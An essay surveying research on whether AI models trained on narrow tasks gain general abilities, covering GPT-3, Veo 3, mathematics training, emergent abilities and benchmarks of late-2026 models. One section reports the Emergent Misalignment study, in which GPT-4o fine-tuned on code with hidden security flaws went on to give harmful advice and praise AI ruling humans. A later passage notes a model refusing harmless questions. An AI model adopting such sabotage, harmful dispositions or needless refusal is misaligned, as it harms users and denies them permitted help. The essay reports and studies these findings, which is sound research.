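In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could learn a range of tasks from the prompt, without changes to its weights. On some tasks it came close to the best systems fine-tuned for them, but it struggled on others. It added two-digit numbers perfectly and got about 80 per cent of three-digit sums right, but it got most longer sums wrong.

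GPT-3 was trained on so much text from the web that the text might have included the test questions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this problem for some of their tests. For arithmetic, they searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have copied most of its answers from the text. But the text must have contained a great deal of other arithmetic. The examples in the prompt may have led GPT-3 to use a skill it already had, without teaching it a new one.

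The experiments with urns of coloured balls address this doubt, because some of the small networks learned to predict draws from urns that weren't in their training data. GPT-3's use of the prompt is also closer to general capability than a list of separate skills would be, since one trained system could attempt whatever task a user described. Prompting has since become the usual way to use language models.

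Something similar may be happening with video. Google DeepMind's Veo 3 generates a video from an opening image and a written instruction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to solve visual problems. For example, they gave it a picture of a maze and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one.

The researchers tried 62 tasks informally, with 12 videos for each, and measured performance more carefully on seven. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid within ten attempts, while Veo 2, released months earlier, solved 14 per cent. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at outlining the edges of objects, against 0.90 for the best specialised system. Veo 3 did worse than chance on puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape in the same way as an example.

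Allowing ten attempts at each maze makes a model look more reliable than it is. If the attempts are independent, a model can solve 78 per cent of the mazes within ten attempts with an average success rate of only about 14 per cent per attempt. The researchers present these results as evidence that the ability exists, and report separately how much the extra attempts help.

The researchers tested Veo through its public service, which passes instructions through a language model before they reach the video generator. The language model may have solved some of the puzzles itself, such as the Sudokus. To check, the researchers gave the opening images for the mazes and several other tasks to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't solve them reliably. The video generator therefore probably did most of the solving on those tasks.

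The larger uncertainty is what Veo 3 learned from. Google hasn't released the training videos, which may include some of the many online clips of people solving mazes. As with Mythos Preview, outsiders have to rely on the developer's statement that it didn't train the model for these tasks. One result suggests that common kinds of footage affected the model's skills. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when the researchers asked for a green background than for a white one, possibly because so many videos use green screens.

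### Narrow training of general models

Another way to study transfer is to train a model that already has many abilities further in one subject and see how its other abilities change. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been through only general pre-training, and trained two versions of it on the same problems.

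One version of the model was fine-tuned on solutions from a larger model, but only those with the right final answer. The other version wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the final answer was right. The table gives both versions' scores, in per cent, on mathematics and eight other tests.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
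| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

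Both versions improved greatly at mathematics. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved on every other test, while the fine-tuned version got worse on six of the eight. More than 20 models from other developers showed a similar pattern, though those models also differed in size and training data.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Because reinforcement learning works on the model's own solutions, it can favour the good ones without altering much else. In mathematics, it mainly affected words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "but" and "so". Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate another model's writing and changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the problem.

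Part of the improvement probably came from better use of abilities the model already had. Planning rose from 10.7 to more than 65 per cent under both methods, and mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning. The original model had no training as an assistant, so it may often have failed to give its answer in the required form. This may also explain why it scored only 10 per cent on questions in a conversation, when the much smaller GPT-2 had scored 55 on that test in 2019, though on a more lenient measure.

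Later studies have made the contrast between the methods less clear. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer from fine-tuning when training was short, but not when it was longer. In models that handle both images and text, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that neither method was clearly better at producing transfer. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found, as Huan and colleagues had, that reinforcement learning on mathematics does less damage to other skills, but it found only limited gains outside mathematics. The safest conclusion is that narrow training of a general model need not make it narrow. There is much less evidence that such training adds new abilities in other subjects.

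Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in areas unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes gave harmful advice or praised the idea of AI ruling humans. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rate of such answers was about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

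When Betley and colleagues kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the effect disappeared. In the original training, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program, and applied it elsewhere.

Other researchers have produced the effect with other models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews similar results from bad medical advice and from reward hacking, and describes evidence that models trained on different narrow datasets undergo nearly the same internal change. One explanation is that training finds a broad change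 of character more easily than a rule that applies only to, say, medical questions. If so, training favours the broad solution for much the same reason that it can favour a rule for adding over a table of sums.

This research concerns a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. GPT-4o could already write harmful advice, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to do so. The result therefore isn't an example of surplus capability and doesn't directly contradict premise 3. But it shows that training can have effects far beyond the subject of the examples, at least in a model that has already learned from a wide range of text.

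### The results compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence that each system had the ability in question, and notes the main reservation.

| System | Training task | Surplus capability tested | Did the data contain examples? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello model | Predict the next move | Tracking the board | Lists of moves, but no boards | Strong, though the task practically requires it |
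| Taxi model, random routes | Predict the next turn | A map of Manhattan | Routes, but no map | Strong for the map; its navigation is unreliable |
| Taxi models, shortest routes | Predict the next turn | A map of Manhattan | Routes, but no map | Mostly against |
| Orbit model | Predict the next position | Newton's law of gravitation | Positions, but no forces | Against, though other set-ups succeeded |
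| Sentiment neuron | Predict the next character | Judging whether a review is favourable | Reviews, but no labels | Strong, but the researchers chose the data for this purpose |
| GPT-2 | Predict the next token | Translating French | Yes, a small amount | Strong, but the ability was poor |
| GPT-3 | Predict the next token | Doing tasks from examples in the prompt | Yes for many tasks, but few of the exact sums | Strong for flexible use of skills, weaker for learning new ones |
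| Veo 3 | Generate video | Solving mazes and other visual problems | Unknown | Moderate |
| Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning | Solve mathematics problems | Programming, planning and other skills | Not in the mathematics training, but probably in pre-training | Moderate for transfer, weak for new abilities |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Write insecure code | None: its dispositions changed | No harmful conversations in the fine-tuning | Strong for a wide change in behaviour |

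## How general the unplanned abilities are

Most of these experiments looked for one ability at a time, but a leading chatbot has many, such as translating a letter, repairing a program and helping to prove a theorem. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that the chatbot is generally capable, because it may only have a long list of separate skills. Whether that objection succeeds depends partly on what "general" means, which researchers define in several incompatible ways.

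### Standards of generality

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They deny that intelligence can be reduced to one scale. For example, making sense of a cluttered scene and solving a verbal puzzle both take intelligence, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count.

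Rough comparisons are still possible. If one system can do everything another can and a great deal more, it is more general however we weight the abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Such comparisons are enough for Premise 3, which concerns only abilities *much wider* than the original task.

Other definitions compare AI with humans. Google DeepMind describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a stricter standard, which requires a system to be indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A system that multiplies huge numbers instantly could meet DeepMind's standard but would fail the stricter one, because no normal human can do that.

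Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, care more about how a system solves problems than about how many it can solve. They reserve the term *emergent intelligence* for solving a broad range of problems with a few simplified ideas, which they call doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, where an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists use it for gravity, electric charge and sound.

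Suppose someone wrote a million separate programs, each excellent at one task, and a switchboard that sent every request to the right one. The collection would be very general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition. It would meet DeepMind's if the million tasks included most of the cognitive tasks that people do. It would fail Krakauer and colleagues' test completely, because the programs share no ideas. It would also fail if general capability includes tasks that nobody prepared the system for, because it could do only the tasks its programs were written for.

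### Many calculators or a few ideas

Krakauer and colleagues think that language models are at best like a collection of separate skills. They grant that the models may have *emergent capabilities*, which are particular skills supported by new internal structure. But a pocket calculator also has many efficient methods built in, and nobody calls it intelligent, because it can't recognize similarities between its methods or adapt one to a new purpose. Gifted mathematicians do this all the time, even though they are often bad at arithmetic.

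Krakauer and colleagues also point to how quickly people learn from instruction. In an experiment they cite, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Trial and error gradually produced a pattern of brain activity that represented which set applied. People who were told the rule could form the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model.

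Language models change their behaviour as soon as a prompt describes a new task, as GPT-3 did when it picked up tasks from a few examples. Test scores can't show whether an instruction also reorganises a model's internal representations. Krakauer and colleagues rightly ask for evidence from inside the network, but they are too dismissive when they call the evidence that the Othello model used its internal board to choose moves "weak". When Li and colleagues altered a disc on that board, the model's predictions changed to match.

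Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that most human thinking would fail the same test. He describes a 1980 study in which people read a story about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army and sending small groups along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the solution without a hint. When the researchers told people to use the story, 76 per cent found at least part of the solution in one version and everyone found it in another.

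Human experts' skills don't carry over well to tasks outside their specialities. Kilov cites studies in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and neurologists diagnosed heart cases poorly. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt. The best bridge players had the most trouble when researchers changed the rules, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices with a new tax law. Kilov concludes that an expert's apparent flexibility usually comes from having seen a great many cases. If we call that intelligence in people, he argues, we should also call an "archipelago of experts", made of millions of specialised modules, a general intelligence.

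This is a good reply to Krakauer and colleagues, because it shows that a generally capable being can have many skills that don't transfer. It is a weaker argument for the archipelago. A neurologist who is bad at diagnosing heart disease could train as a cardiologist, and already knows how to drive, cook and argue. One learner picked up all those skills and can pick up more, whereas a fixed set of modules has no such learner. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills captures this difference better than a count of skills does.

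The dispute matters less to the argument from design-goal mismatch than it seems to, because Premise 3 limits how much a system can do, not how elegantly it does it. If training on one narrow task had produced thousands of separate, dissimilar abilities, the premise would be wrong about that system, even if Krakauer and colleagues were right to deny that it was intelligent.

### Marks of the training task

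The best evidence that next-token prediction affects everything a model does comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). (Autoregression means predicting each word from those before it.) McCoy and colleagues propose studying a system by asking what problem it developed to solve, as biologists do. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, has a better memory for places than related birds that rely less on buried food. Language models are trained to predict text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

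One of their tests used *shift ciphers*, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". To decode it, you move each letter back 13 places. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, so a person who can decode a sensible sentence this way can decode nonsense too.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made less likely versions by replacing some words with surprising ones of the same length. They shuffled most of the words to make very unlikely versions, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

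To see how this could happen, suppose the model is unsure of its decoding and has two candidate answers, and the right one fits the coded letters ten times as well as the wrong one. If both are equally likely as English, the odds favor the right answer 10 to 1. If the right answer is a jumble a thousand times less likely than a fluent wrong answer, the odds favor the wrong answer 100 to 1. A model that applied the rule perfectly would be certain of its decoding, so likelihood would not affect its answer.

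How often a task appears in the training text also matters. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of 2. GPT-4 was much better at decoding it, even though larger shifts take more steps, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out. These ciphers therefore separate how hard a task is from how common it is. GPT-4's wrong answers could still be fluent. It decoded a message about something not being "exactly planned from the beginning", written with the rare shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

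McCoy and colleagues claim only that such cases are harder for language models, not that the models can't handle them. They compare the effect to human back pain, which biologists partly blame on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. The comparison fits both sides of the argument about narrow training, because a system's origins can predict its particular weaknesses without preventing new abilities, such as walking upright.

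A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. It decoded 92 per cent of the messages with the most likely answers and 47 per cent of those with the least likely. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them grew from 38 to 45 percentage points. The odds ratio between the two groups also grew, from about 7 to about 13.

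Reinforcement learning did more to reduce the effect of rare tasks. The model was 99.9 per cent accurate at the unusual task of forming acronyms from the second letters of words, against 100 per cent for ordinary acronyms, but it wrote far more reasoning for the unusual task. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", the model was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

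A similar effect may remain in current models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or overlooked a change to a familiar question, such as a well-known riddle, and answered the original. A preference for likely text would explain these mistakes, though Kelly and colleagues don't test that explanation. The mistakes made up less than 1 per cent of all answers, and people make them too. Three of the four people asked about a treaty that never existed named a real one.

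### Abilities that appear suddenly

If new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow, even a complete list of what today's models can do is little help in predicting what later models will do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

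Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would then mean that the model gets a single digit right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. Measured this way, progress is steady and slows slightly, from a gain of about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models to about 13 between the last two.

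The choice of score doesn't explain every jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the *random seed*, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. At many network sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scores with a continuous measure based on loss.

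The share of networks that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one network of each size, so they can mistake a gradual change in the odds of success for a sudden change in ability. Suppose one network in ten learns a skill at one size and nine in ten learn it at the next. A laboratory that trains one of each has an 81 per cent chance of seeing the smaller network fail and the larger one succeed, which would look like a sudden gain in ability.

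Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model with 0.5 billion weights. They made 80 versions by randomly resetting part of the model, then continued training each one on news articles and a small share of multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the text, some versions learned to answer in the required form and others scored almost nothing. A model three times as large learned to answer in that form every time.

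*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why such abilities appear. The researchers studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size trained from different random starting points. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

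In each case the ability appeared when certain *attention heads*, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, stopped spreading their attention almost evenly. Some began attending to the previous token and others to the number that needed copying. Baherwani and colleagues took a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared and gave 16 of its heads the later attention patterns. This change alone produced most of the ability.

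Researchers also trained networks on artificial tasks that required finding a few relevant bits among many. These tasks resembled the parity problem, in which knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve predictions. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Some abilities may therefore appear suddenly because learning only part of the necessary pattern lowers the loss little or not at all.

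These were small models, and larger ones gained the tested abilities more reliably, so chance may matter less for easy skills in the largest models. It could still matter for skills only just within their reach. The results count against inferring abilities from the training task alone, because one network can have an ability that another with the same task, data and size lacks entirely.

Forecasters can usually predict a larger model's overall loss, which falls smoothly with size. For a particular ability, they would do better to estimate the probability that it will appear than to give a date or a model size. They can also watch for the skills it depends on. For example, Nolfi cites evidence that language models learned to recognise checkmate only after they were good at telling legal chess moves from illegal ones.

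According to Krakauer and colleagues, some researchers attribute many supposedly separate emergent abilities to larger models' greater skill at using the examples in a prompt, together with training in following instructions. If they are right, many of these abilities depend on the same flexible skill.

### Whether human text sets a limit

Nolfi suggests that a model trained to predict human writing will gain only the kinds of ability that the people who wrote it have, because human minds shaped human language and so human abilities should be enough to understand it. This hypothesis allows for superhuman performance, since a model can combine the knowledge of many people and take in thousands of words at once. Nolfi mentions a network that learned several Atari games by imitating a different expert system for each, and outscored some of those systems.

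The mathematics of 2026 looks like a counterexample, because it included solutions to two problems that no human writer had known how to solve. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

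Nolfi could reply that people already prove theorems, so a better proof is superhuman performance and not a new kind of ability. He could also point out that both companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, while his claim is limited to systems that learn only by prediction. He explicitly contrasts those systems with ones that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which discovered Go strategies that people hadn't known.

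These replies save the hypothesis but leave it with few practical implications. If solving a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859 counts as using a familiar ability unusually well, the bound rules out almost nothing that people hope for or fear from AI. It is also hard to say what would count as a new kind of ability, since one can describe nearly any achievement as a better version of something people do.

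Models trained only on prediction are a fairer test. Chinchilla compressed photographs and recorded speech by predicting their raw data, which no human writer can do. Krakauer and colleagues mention similar evidence that models trained on language can extend sequences of measurements from physical systems without further training. Nolfi could call both ordinary pattern recognition, but then the problem of vague kinds returns.

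Nolfi also infers too quickly that the abilities needed to understand a text are enough to predict it. Predicting a text can take an ability that its author didn't need, as Yudkowsky's list of prime factors illustrates, so human abilities may be enough to write and understand all of the training text but not to predict it. Training won't necessarily produce the missing ability. Nolfi's limit is therefore more plausible as a description of what models usually learn from prediction than as a ceiling on what they can learn from it.

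### The models of late 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports this, along with independent researchers' complaint that the model's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. The model's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the set-up matters, but even the lower score came from unfamiliar games.

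Kelly and colleagues tested the other end of the range, with tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their 544 questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. Every model answered each question six times, without tools.

The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the same five models scored 80.5 to 92.4 per cent, averaging 85.8. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 per cent on single attempts to 63 per cent, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

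Some of this fall is expected, because each of the 16 attempts is another chance to fail. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time, so if its errors had been spread at random, it would have been right 16 times in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. It managed 92.4 per cent because it nearly always failed on the same few questions and nearly always succeeded on the rest.

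The model failed these questions even though it could solve at least one other question in every group. To a person the four questions call for the same skill, so a model that fails only one of them seems to lack a fully general method, which is some evidence for the long-list view. However, 73 per cent of all the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, often involving partly hidden objects. A person with a perfectly general method of counting will also get the wrong total if they overlook a mug.

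The test also makes models look worse than they would in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers, working with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models. This was after the researchers had removed any question that more than one of its four testers failed. The testers didn't answer the variants or repeat their answers, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

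In the larger pool of questions from which the researchers chose the final set, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on vision, while the order was reversed for models. More reasoning helped models mainly with text. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent in mathematics and step-by-step tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent in vision.

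Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, *strange intelligence*. They argue that a bizarre mistake no more proves that a model lacks general intelligence than optical illusions prove that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't establish broad ability in a machine, even if it goes with broad ability in people. Both points are sound, but some failures still matter more than others. Misjudging where objects are would affect almost everything a robot did, whereas failing at reversed acronyms would affect almost nothing.

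The leading models are already highly general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, since they can pursue an enormous range of goals, though mostly in environments made of text, images and software. How general they are by DeepMind's definition depends on which cognitive tasks are on the list. They do very well if most of the tasks are written, and less well if many require seeing exactly where things are. They fail the strict standard that Schneider describes in both directions, because they are better at mathematics than any normal human and worse than most humans at counting mugs.

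Krakauer and colleagues' standard is the hardest to apply, because a high score could come from a few powerful ideas or from a vast number of special cases. GPT-6 Astra tends to reduce unfamiliar games to short logical rules, which looks like using a few powerful ideas. The failures on closely related questions look more like the result of separate skills, and the same model can evidently show both patterns.
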